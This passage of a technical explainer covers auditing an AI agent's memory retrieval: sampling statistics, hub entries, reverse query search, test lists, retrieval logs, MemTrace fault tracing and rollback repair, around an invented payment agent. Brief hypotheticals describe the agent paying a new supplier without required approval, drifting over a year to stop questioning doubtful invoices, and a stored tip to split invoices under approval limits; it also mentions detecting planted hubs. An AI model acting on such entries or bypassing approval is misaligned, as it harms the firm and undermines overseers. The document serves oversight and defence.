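Suppose the payment agent has 200 entries, and an auditor runs 1,000 queries sampled from its recent work, each returning five entries (k = 5). That gives 5,000 results, an average of 25 per entry. Suppose also that two entries together account for 800 of those results, and that 22 entries, including Priya's rule, never appear.

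*MINER* (2026) reports similar counts from a real image search with 8,231 queries, 3,248 images and the ten best results for each query, which also averages about 25 places per image. The most retrieved image appeared 212 times, and 1.6% of the images, about 52, never appeared. If places had been assigned at random, any given image would have had about a one in 100 billion chance of getting none. So when an item never appears at this average, either the ranking disfavors it or the probe set has no queries it is relevant to.

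An entry that never surfaces in a sample of queries may still surface later. If it surfaces for a share p of the agent's queries, the chance that 1,000 independently sampled queries all miss it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if none of the 1,000 queries brings the entry up, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it surfaces for no more than about 0.3% of queries. At 10,000 queries a day, that could still be 30 times a day. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries sampled, so getting it down to once a day takes about 30,000 queries without an appearance.

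The 0.3% bound applies to a single entry that the auditor picked in advance. A bound that holds for all 200 entries at once with the same confidence is higher, at about 0.8%, or 83 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, but an agent's queries cluster by task. If the 1,000 queries came from 50 tasks, and the queries within each task were so alike that they all surfaced an entry or all missed it, the auditor would have only 50 independent observations, and the bound would be about 6%. Sampling one query from each of 1,000 tasks avoids the problem.

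How much a zero matters depends on the entry. Suppose one of the 22 entries reads "Split large invoices to stay under the approval limit." An overseer would never want it to surface, and 30 times a day is far too many, so the sensible response is to delete it, whatever the count. The sample gives almost no information about Priya's rule. If one query in 500 concerns a first payment to a supplier, 1,000 queries contain about two such cases. The rule's count would be about two if it surfaced every time the agent needed it, and zero if it never did. To test the rule, the auditor has to sample from the cases where it applies.

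### Entries that surface for almost everything

The two entries that took 800 places are also worth checking because they may be hubs, which are items that appear in the results of very many queries. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that exposure becomes more unequal across items as the number of dimensions grows, and that hubs can turn up in the results of unrelated queries. *HypRAG* (2026) explains that hubs arise because a text whose embedding lies near the centre of all the embeddings is fairly close to everything.

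The share of entries that never come up depends on the number of test queries, so audits are comparable only if they use the same numbers of queries and entries. *HypRAG* reports a test with 100,000 passages, 6,980 queries and ten results per query, in which one way of building the embeddings left 97.45% of the passages without a single appearance. The searches had only 69,800 places to fill, so at least 30.2% of the passages would have been missed under any ranking. The result is still extreme, since about 2,550 passages filled all of those places.

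*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which describes a tool for finding planted hubs, states that a normal document appears for 2% to 5% of queries and a hub for 20% to 50% or more. A hub appears for queries on many unrelated topics and stays in the results when a query is slightly reworded. In the invented audit, an average entry appears for 2.5% of queries, while the two hubs appear for about 40%.

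Some hubs are relevant to the queries that bring them up. "The company pays all suppliers in euros" could reasonably come up for most payments. But a hub such as "Thanks, that was quick!" takes a place from a useful entry whenever it comes up, and the two hubs together take 16% of all places. An auditor can delete such an entry or change the scoring. In *MINER*, a correction for items that are close to many others at once reduced the share of images that never appeared from 1.6% to 0.4%. It had less effect on the worst hub, whose count fell from 212 to 182.

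### Starting from the entry

An overseer worried about one entry may prefer to start with that entry and look for the queries that surface it. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Exposing Query Identification for Search Transparency*. They had web search in mind, where people may want to know which searches bring up a page about them. They argue that past search logs are a poor guide because the documents and the ranking keep changing, and because someone with sensitive content needs to know before a search exposes it.

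The exact, brute-force method is to run every query in a large collection through the search, then look up which queries returned each document. A shortcut is to embed the queries once, store them as if they were documents, and search them using the document as the search text. This returns a list of the queries closest to the document.

The query closest to an entry may not bring it up, because the result also depends on the other entries. On the compass from the theory section, suppose Priya's rule points north, a note about the printing company points 25 degrees east of north, and every other entry points south. With k = 1, a query 20 degrees east of north brings up the note, which is closer to it than the rule is. A query 50 degrees west of north is much further from the rule but brings it up, because no other entry is closer. Of these two queries, a reversed search for the one nearest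 to the rule would return the first, which doesn't bring the rule up.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to correct for this. They started from ANCE, an encoder for document search, left its weights unchanged, and added layers that adjust its embeddings. To make training examples, they

1. ran 50,000 queries through the ordinary search and saved the 100 best passages for each;
2. picked 200,000 of the passages that had come up;
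3. collected the queries nearest to each of those passages, and looked up in the saved results how high each query had ranked it, if at all.

Training then adjusted the embeddings so that a passage lies closer to queries for which it ranks high than to queries for which it ranks low or isn't retrieved.

Their score compares the list of queries that the method returns with the best possible list. A query earns more credit the higher it ranks the passage and the earlier it appears in the list. Suppose query A ranks the passage first and query B ranks it third. With the settings they use most, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5² = 0.25, and each step down the list multiplies the credit by 0.9. The ideal list, A then B, earns 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225. A list that puts a useless query before A and B earns 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 1.1025, so its score is 1.1025 / 1.225 = 0.90.

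The method was tested on 20,000 new passages from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. In the last column of the table, every exposing query counts equally, wherever it ranks.

| Method | Score | Score without position weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25), roles swapped | 0.624 | 0.840 |
| ANCE, roles swapped | 0.685 | 0.887 |
| ANCE, roles swapped, with the trained layers | 0.834 | 0.984 |
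| Brute force | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column matters more to an auditor, who wants as many of the exposing queries as possible and can sort them afterwards. More training data raised the main score to 0.883, and the score fell gradually as the researchers added new queries without retraining. Some passages had hundreds of exposing queries, while many had few or none.

No published study seems to have tried the swap on an agent's memory, where brute force is often practical. Comparing 100,000 queries with 200 entries takes 20 million similarity scores, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly once the queries have embeddings. The swap becomes useful when each search takes a lot of computation, for example because a language model re-ranks the candidates. An auditor can then use it to pick a few hundred promising queries and run only those through the full search. The full search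 rules out queries that don't bring up the entry, but it can't recover queries that the swap missed. Both methods are limited to the queries in the collection, and the swap also requires access to the encoder.

### Exposure and relevance

A simpler idea would be to ask a language model which questions an entry answers. Li and colleagues point out that this finds the queries to which a document is relevant, which can differ from the queries that expose it. The invoice from the new printing company is relevant to Priya's rule and doesn't surface it. "When is Priya on holiday?" may well surface it, although the rule has no bearing on the question. The two properties combine in four ways:

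| | The rule surfaces | The rule doesn't surface |
|---|---|---|
| The task falls under the rule | The agent can follow it | The agent may pay without asking |
| The task doesn't fall under it | The rule takes another entry's place | No effect |

Retrievability counts both rows of the first column together. An auditor of protective rules needs *findability*, a measure from a 2023 paper of that name. It counts only the queries to which an entry is relevant, so the entry's score doesn't drop when irrelevant queries fail to retrieve it.

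*With Argus Eyes* builds a similar score for encyclopedia subjects. The queries for each subject are other subjects that Wikidata links to it, as it links St. Martin's Church to Romanesque architecture. The search ranks the subject among 799 unrelated ones, and the score is the share of queries for which it ranks in the top 50. Random ranking would score about 0.06. Contriever, an older encoder, averaged about 0.11, though many of the links are loose and a good search might reasonably miss them.

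Predictions from the paper's small models correlated with this score at about 0.65 to 0.8, depending on the encoder. The paper's remedy is to index an extra version of each risky document with explanatory text added, which raised search quality by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The equivalent for Priya's rule would be a second copy that lists the situations where it applies, such as "new supplier, first invoice, unknown company", though this copy would also compete with other entries.

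The lower left cell of the table matters when an entry should stay out of a task. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) checks whether each retrieved record was eligible, based on its scope, the policies that apply to it and whether it is still in force. In that framework, software filters the candidates before ranking them and checks the results again before writing the prompt. An auditor can apply the same eligibility checks to every entry a probe set brings up.

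### Queries that resemble the agent's own

All these counts depend on the queries used. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024) tested how strong this dependence is in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*. Researchers without records of real searches usually make up queries from the documents, for instance from frequent words and word pairs. Sinha and colleagues generated queries in four such ways for three collections, ran them through BM25, and compared the results with those for real searches from a 2006 AOL search log. The table shows the correlation between items' retrievability under made-up queries and under real ones.

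| Collection | Gini, real queries | Gini, made-up queries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.60 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Web pages | 0.65 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.09–0.31 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.03–0.31 |

Even the best of the four methods accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the real scores, and all four made exposure look more equal than it was. The AOL log is an imperfect standard, because people were searching the web in 2006, not a news archive or the Wikipedia of 2023, and the study covers only keyword search. But an auditor who asks a language model to write one question per stored entry is doing much the same thing, and would probably also overestimate how equal exposure is.

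An agent's queries have features that made-up questions lack. *AgentIR* (2026) describes searches restricted to one session or to one kind of record, such as the last output of a particular tool. A probe set without those filters tests a different search. The paper also found that, for three types of question in LongMemEval, the typical answer was among the most recent 20% to 27% of sessions in the chat history. A probe set that copies this pattern would rarely test whether a search finds a rule that someone mentioned a year ago.

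The most reliable source of test queries is the agent itself. An auditor can give it tasks and save the queries it writes. This captures the wording, the filters and the cases in which the agent doesn't search at all. The saved queries go out of date when a developer upgrades the language model or changes its instructions, because the new version may word its searches differently. They can also go out of date when the memory changes, since the agent may base its next query on an entry it has just retrieved.

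### How new entries push old ones out

The store keeps growing after the audit. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) models what happens to a rare item when common ones accumulate around it. In its example, a film collection gains more and more ordinary crime films, which crowd film noir out of the results.

Let I be the chance that a new entry lands closer to a given query than the target does. After N new entries, about N × I of them outrank the target. Ashrafi and Roth prove that the target's chance of making a shortlist of length L collapses once N exceeds L / I. Suppose one in a hundred new notes about invoices lands closer to the printing company's invoice than Priya's rule does. With five places, the critical number is 500. If the notes land independently of one another, the chance that the rule still surfaces is

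| New notes about invoices | Average number that outrank the rule | Chance that the rule surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3% |

An audit after 200 notes would probably pass, and one after 1,000 would almost certainly fail, even though the rule and the settings had not changed. The 1% figure is invented, and the theorem concerns large collections that serve many users. Ashrafi and Roth expect the collapse to come sooner in practice, because real texts cluster. A memory system that merges similar notes would delay the collapse.

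Retesting after a new entry takes little compute if the search ranks by cosine similarity alone. The new entry can change a saved result only by scoring higher than the entry in fifth place, so the software needs one new score per probe to find out which results have changed. With hybrid retrieval, each new entry also alters how rare a word is and how the software rescales the scores, so the auditor has to rerun the whole probe set.

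### A fixed list of situations

For rules that must surface, a developer can keep a fixed list of situations and rerun it after every change, much as programmers rerun their tests after editing code. Each item should be a task and not a query, so that the agent has to write the query. For Priya's rule, the list might include

- an invoice from a caterer that the firm has never paid;
- a message from a manager who wants a new courier paid today;
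- a monthly batch of 40 invoices, one of them from a new supplier;
- an invoice from the electricity company that the firm has paid for years, where the rule isn't needed.

The tasks should not mention Priya, approval or first payments. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind for software agents. In one, a user mentions while discussing something else that every public endpoint (an address where a program accepts outside requests) must limit how often anyone can call it. Later the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The researchers also checked whether other sessions accidentally repeated the rule and whether the requests hinted at it.

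Liu and colleagues' search retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios they checked, though the model often failed to act on it. The systems in *Keep It InMind* did far worse on indirect requests. But each of Liu and colleagues' histories had only ten sessions, and the search returned ten blocks of text, most of them whole sessions, so it could leave out very little. A test store needs to be about as large and crowded as the real one. The sample is also small enough that 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a retrieval failure rate of up to 14%.

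The same arithmetic gives a target length for the list. If the rule comes up in all 59 situations on a list, the developer can be 95% confident that it will be missed in fewer than 5% of future situations. With 299 out of 299, that limit drops to 1%. This holds only if the listed situations are a random sample of future ones, which a handwritten list never is. Situations taken from the agent's past work come closer.

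*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this kind of check. Each test question is paired with the memories that should come up for it, and some questions test whether several come up together. For example, a user who has mentioned liking fedoras, beanies and bucket hats on separate occasions asks which hats to pack for a trip with mixed weather. The software works with any memory system that can store a conversation, run a search and list all its entries. It uses the full list to check whether a memory that didn't come up was in the store.

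The developer should run the test on a copy of the store, because with scoring like Smallville's the test itself would raise the rank of Priya's rule. The payment tool should be a dummy. The software should repeat each situation several times, since the agent may word its query differently each time. It should record whether the rule surfaced, its rank, and how far its score is from the fifth-place score. A rule that slips from first place to fourth over three months still passes, but the developer can see the trend and act on it.

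The list needs to be rerun after any change to the encoder, the chunking, the weights, k, the re-ranker or the language model, and at regular intervals as the store grows. Rewording a failing rule until it passes may help, but the situations used for the rewording no longer give independent evidence, so some should stay unused until the rewording is finished. If a rule still fails and a miss would have serious consequences, the rule belongs in text that loads in full, or in code.

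Rules that the agent picks up while working have no list of test requests. When the software saves such a rule, it could draft a list from generated requests like ConMem's, immediately run the search for each one, and alert the operator if the search doesn't return the new entry. Generated requests can miss the situations that matter, as ConMem's often did, so a person should review the drafted list for any rule that protects money or data.

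## Logging retrieval and tracing a failure back to its cause

No list of test situations will catch every failure. Suppose the agent pays the new printing company without asking Priya, and the firm notices a month later. By then the store has grown and the operator may have upgraded the encoder, so repeating the search may not return what the agent received when it paid. To find the cause, the operator needs a retrieval log, a record the software writes during each search.

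### What the log has to hold

The saved prompt shows whether Priya's rule reached the model. If the rule is missing, the prompt doesn't show why, and the operator has to rebuild the search step by step from six kinds of record.

| What the software saves | What the operator can learn about the payment |
|---|---|
| The query as the encoder and the keyword index received it, with any filters and the time | Whether the search text mentioned suppliers or only printing, and whether a date filter excluded the rule |
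| The store at that moment, with timestamps, importance ratings and embeddings | Whether the rule was there, and in what words |
| The versions of the encoder and index, the weights and k | How to repeat the search, or run it with one setting changed |
| The candidates and their scores at each stage, including those below the cutoff | Whether the rule ranked 6th or 160th |
| The re-ranker's input, in order, and its unedited output | Whether the re-ranker dropped the rule |
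| The final prompt | Whether the rule reached the model, and which entries came with it |

The memory products described earlier show operators only part of this information, usually the returned entries and sometimes their scores. The agent's transcript can't replace the query record, because some software rewrites the query before the search. The transcript does show whether the agent searched before it paid, and if it didn't, there is no search to reconstruct.

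The candidates below the cutoff are the easiest part of a retrieval log to leave out, but they matter most when tracing why a search did not return a rule. For a store of 200 entries, the software can save every entry's first-stage score for each search in a few kilobytes.

### Which parts replay exactly

In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated searches return the same results, running each set-up five times. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a language model text found by a search.) Three encoders each produced identical embeddings every time. With fixed random seeds and the same data, exact search and three kinds of approximate search also returned identical lists every time, even when four computers shared the work. Approximate search therefore doesn't have to make results vary between runs.

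Other changes did alter the results. Two encoders shared only about half of their top 50 documents. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 shifted the embeddings slightly, though the researchers did not measure whether this changed any ranking. Adding 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 pushed out about 20% of the original top 50 on average, and the remaining documents kept their order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so an exact search would probably have dropped about as many. The snapshot of the store therefore matters more for a replay than the type of index.

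These results depend on fixed seeds and a controlled build. A live index grows entry by entry, and an operator who rebuilds it from a snapshot may insert the entries in a different order. That can change the results of HNSW, a common index that links each entry to some of its near neighbours and searches by following the links. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), inserting the same data in random order instead of file order raised accuracy in the top ten by 1.98 points on one dataset and 0.12 on another. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) also found that HNSW is sensitive to insertion order. A log for such a system needs the index file, or the seed and the order of insertion. A store of a few hundred entries can avoid the problem by using exact search.

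Saving the embeddings also protects against the loss of an encoder. If a company withdraws the hosted encoder that an agent used in May, the operator can still recalculate May's cosine similarities from the saved numbers. However, the operator can no longer test a reworded query, because that would need a new embedding from the old encoder.

When a language model re-ranks retrieved memories, rerunning that step may not give the same order. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ranked items for the same 30 prompts, 20 times each, at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Average quality hardly changed with temperature, but the repeated lists differed more at each higher setting. According to *Validating Formal Specifications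 with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully solve this because hardware effects can still change the output, and GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature at all.

The operator therefore has to save the re-ranker's original, unedited output and not rely on running it again. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) notes that a model that writes out a whole ranked list may leave out some candidates. Once the software has added these to the end of the list, an omitted rule looks like one that the re-ranker judged and placed last.

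Rerunning the re-ranker on its saved input can still show whether a failure is likely to recur. If it drops Priya's rule in 19 of 20 runs, the operator has found a lasting fault. If it drops the rule in only one, the failure happened by chance and will occasionally affect other payments. The operator can likewise replay the final prompt through the agent's own model many times and use leave-one-out tests to look for the entries that affected the result.

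### Storage and privacy

The storage needed for logging depends mostly on how the software saves the memory store. The embeddings of 200 entries take up about 1.2 MB if each embedding has 1,536 numbers of four bytes each. If an agent searches 10,000 times a day, saving a full copy with each search would take about 12 GB a day. If the software instead saves each change to the store with its time, the operator can rebuild the store as it was at any moment, and the changes take up a few hundred kilobytes a day at most for a store of this size. The record of each search might then take 30 KB, mostly for the final prompt, or about 300 MB a day.

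A shared format for such records is developing. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has added a record type for retrieval. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still labels the rules for recording model calls as in development.

Privacy is the harder problem, because the log repeats users' words in the query, the memory entries and the prompt. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires tools that record prompts and answers to let users turn recording off, and gives privacy as the first reason. An operator who turns recording off loses the only record of what the model received.

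Logging full prompts makes deletion harder. If an employee asks the firm to delete a note about her health, copies may remain in hundreds of saved prompts. The software can reduce this problem by logging only each entry's identifier and storing its text and embedding in one place, so the operator has to delete the note only once. The log will still show that some entry ranked fourth, but nobody can replay that prompt exactly.

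### How MemTrace finds the step that went wrong

A complete log can be too long to read. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded everything that four memory systems did while processing long conversations. Each system's records ran to more than a million tokens, and those of the more complex systems approached ten million. A chronological log is also hard to use because the cause may be recorded far from the failure. For example, an agent may store a user's preference correctly, overwrite it by mistake weeks later, and give a wrong answer weeks after that.

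Deng and colleagues therefore record the memory system's activity as a graph. They add short statements to the system's code that save every operation, such as a model call, a search or a filter, and every variable that goes in or comes out, such as a message, an entry or a prompt. Arrows connect each operation to its inputs and outputs. When an operation rewrites an entry, the graph keeps both versions as separate items. The average graph has about 2,260 items and 3,610 connections.

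Suppose Priya mentions in January that she wants to see new suppliers before the first payment, and the software saves this correctly. In March, a model that tidies the store rewrites the entry as "Priya takes an interest in suppliers". In June, the agent pays the printing company. MemTrace is meant to identify the March rewrite as the *earliest decisive fault*. An operation qualifies if

- its output was wrong although everything that led up to it was right, and
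- the agent would have succeeded if that output had been right and every later step had worked perfectly.

If several operations qualify, the earliest one counts. Deng and colleagues treat the second condition as a thought experiment and don't rerun the system with the correction, because this could mean replaying hundreds of interactions for each suspected operation, and a later step might fail anyway. So an operator who repairs the March rewrite may find that the re-ranker now drops the restored rule.

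To find the fault, a language model walks through the graph:

1. The software searches the original messages, using the failed question together with the correct answer, and puts the eight best matches and the question on a list.
2. The model takes the earliest item on the list and inspects each operation that used or produced it.
3. If the operation worked correctly, the model adds the relevant outputs to the list and goes back to step 2.
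4. If the operation is the decisive fault, the model stops.

In the example, the model would start from Priya's January message, find that the software had saved it correctly, follow the entry forward and stop at the rewrite. If nobody had rewritten the entry, the model would go on to the June search and check whether the rule was among the candidates and whether the re-ranker kept it.

The walk begins with a ranked search, so it can miss evidence just as the agent can. With the correct answer included, the search found 70% of the relevant messages on average. It found 90% on LoCoMo but only 39% on RealMem, where the messages are longer and the questions more open-ended.

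A second version, MemTrace-OBS, drops the arrows and lists the operations in time order in one long text. The model searches this text for words and patterns, much as coding agents search files.

### How often it finds the right step

To test both versions, Deng and colleagues ran the four memory systems on three benchmarks and collected 1,514 wrong answers. Five of the researchers reviewed samples of these, with three people labelling each case, until they had 40 genuine failures per system. They excluded 67 cases in which the benchmark's question or answer was faulty and three in which the judge was wrong, so about 30% of the apparent failures they reviewed were not failures of the memory system.

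The table shows how often each method, running on GPT-5.4, named the same operation as the researchers. The first method gives the model the end of the log, up to 600,000 tokens, in one piece.

| Memory system | Log in one piece | MemTrace | MemTrace-OBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context (recent history kept in the prompt) | 0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Raw pieces, embedding search | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
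| Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS, with several search stages | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| All 160 cases | 18.8% | 38.1% | 46.3% |

The text search tends to jump to operations near the end of the log, which helps when the failure is in the search or the answer. Following the arrows helps more when the system lost the information early, as Mem0 often did. MemTrace used about 1.9 million tokens and took four minutes per case, while MemTrace-OBS used about 0.3 million tokens and took one minute.

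On the 120 cases without the long-context system, MemTrace's accuracy was 44%. It rose to 54% when the researchers supplied the messages that contained the evidence, and to 58% when they also described how the memory system works. A developer testing on a benchmark can supply both. The operator of a live agent can describe the system but often doesn't know which old message mattered.

The human labels are also imperfect. Pairs of researchers disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they both labelled. The researchers could also consult a simple automatic method that suggested a faulty operation, which may have influenced some labels. Even so, the best method in the main test pointed to the wrong step more often than the right one, so an operator should check its answer against the log.

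The diagnoses can still help on average. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace's results to decide which of Mem0's three prompts to rewrite, and after three rounds Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote the prompts without tracing the failures, the score fell to 44.7%.

### Failures in the search itself

All three systems that searched their memory often failed to retrieve the evidence, partly because each returned only ten entries. In some of the EverMemOS failures, the first search found the needed entry, but the re-ranker left it out of the final ten. An auditor who saw only the full store and the prompt could not distinguish this from a case where the first search missed the entry. The two failures need different repairs, so the auditor also needs the list of candidates sent to the re-ranker.

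EverMemOS has another step that can fail without any sign in the prompt. After the first search, a model checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. If it wrongly classifies them as sufficient, the system never runs its second search. A summary that GPT-5.4 wrote from MemTrace's results describes a case in which the system treated a plan to book campsites as a completed booking and stopped searching. It also describes re-ranking that placed older entries on a topic above the latest update. Deng and colleagues caution that these summaries may contain errors because the diagnoses they are based on do.

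### Slow changes have no failed answer

MemTrace works only after somebody has noticed a failure, and it needs the correct answer to the question, which is usually unavailable in a live system. Without that answer, the opening search found 60% of the relevant messages instead of 70%. Adding the system's own wrong answer to the search raised this to 62%.

A slow change in an agent's goals meets neither requirement. Suppose that over a year the payment agent saves dozens of remarks praising quick payment and gradually stops questioning doubtful invoices. No single payment is clearly wrong, and nobody can say which one the agent should have handled differently, so MemTrace has no failed case to trace back from.

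If a retrieval log includes snapshots of the memory store, the operator can run the same 100 invoices against the January and December snapshots, with the same model and settings, and compare how often the agent raises a question. The operator can also compare the two logs to find entries that were retrieved in only one run. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a person has to suspect a change, choose suitable invoices and decide whether the difference is a fault.

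### Repairing what a faulty memory has touched

Deleting a wrong entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied its content into other entries. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-stage method for repairing such errors, called dependency-guided rollback repair. In one of its cases, a customer's order had a 30-day refund window, but a faulty update changed a stored summary to 45 days, and the agent then gave the customer the wrong figure.

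While the agent works, the software records which memories and earlier steps each step used, and which memories that step produced. These records form a graph that links user messages, memories, claims, plans, tool calls, results and answers.

To find the affected steps, the software starts from the faulty update and follows the links forward. In the refund case, it reached five memories and 16 steps. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later.

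An affected step may still be sound if it has independent support. The software keeps an affected claim, plan or answer if it cites at least one unaffected memory, claim or tool result. This rule is loose, since it would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget even if an unaffected source supported only the destination. In the refund case, the software kept four affected memories because they had other support.

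The software uses fixed rules to build a repair plan. It marks the faulty memory for deletion and the unsupported steps as invalid. It schedules reruns only for the step that produced the faulty memory and for the unsupported steps that led to the final answer.

In selective replay, the software deletes the faulty memory, then reruns the scheduled steps in their original order with the repaired memory store. In the refund case, this restored the 30-day figure in both the summary and the answer.

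Wang and colleagues inserted faulty memories into 150 artificial cases from shopping, travel and customer support, then tested the method on them with GPT-4o. A case "recovered" if the new answer was correct. "Recurred" is the share of recovered cases that failed when the software loaded the repaired store and asked the last question again.

| Repair method | Recovered | Recurred | Model calls per case |
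|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Rollback repair, but rerunning nearly every type of step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Selective replay saves computation, but errors recur more often after it. They recurred most often with stale memories, where an update had failed and an old entry had stayed active. The error came back in 78.1% of the recovered cases of this type. One possible reason is that the repair removes the old entry but doesn't always write the newer one that should have replaced it.

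The advantage over the language-model planner also depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, rollback repair recovered 73.3% of cases and the planner 74.0%. With Qwen3.6-27B, rollback repair recovered 66.0% and the planner 61.3%. Rollback repair had lower recurrence than the planner on both models, but higher recurrence with GPT-4o. On 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several faulty memories, rollback repair recovered 68.0% and the next best method 54.0%.

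The tests provide little evidence of how errors spread through the store, because the software almost never had to remove a derived memory. It considered 143 such memories across the 150 cases, and 141 had other support. The links in the graph are also uncertain, because they depend partly on the model's own account. The prompts ask the model to list the memories and earlier steps it relied on. If the model acts on an entry without listing it, the software won't find the steps that followed from that entry.

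Wang and colleagues assume that other methods have already identified the faulty memories. MemTrace could supply part of that diagnosis, but it names an operation, not a memory, and its errors would carry over into the repair. Neither paper tests the two together. Even with a correct diagnosis, the repair method would not help with the payment to the printing company if Priya's rule was correct but ranked too low, because there would be no faulty memory to delete. It also cannot undo a payment that the agent has already made.
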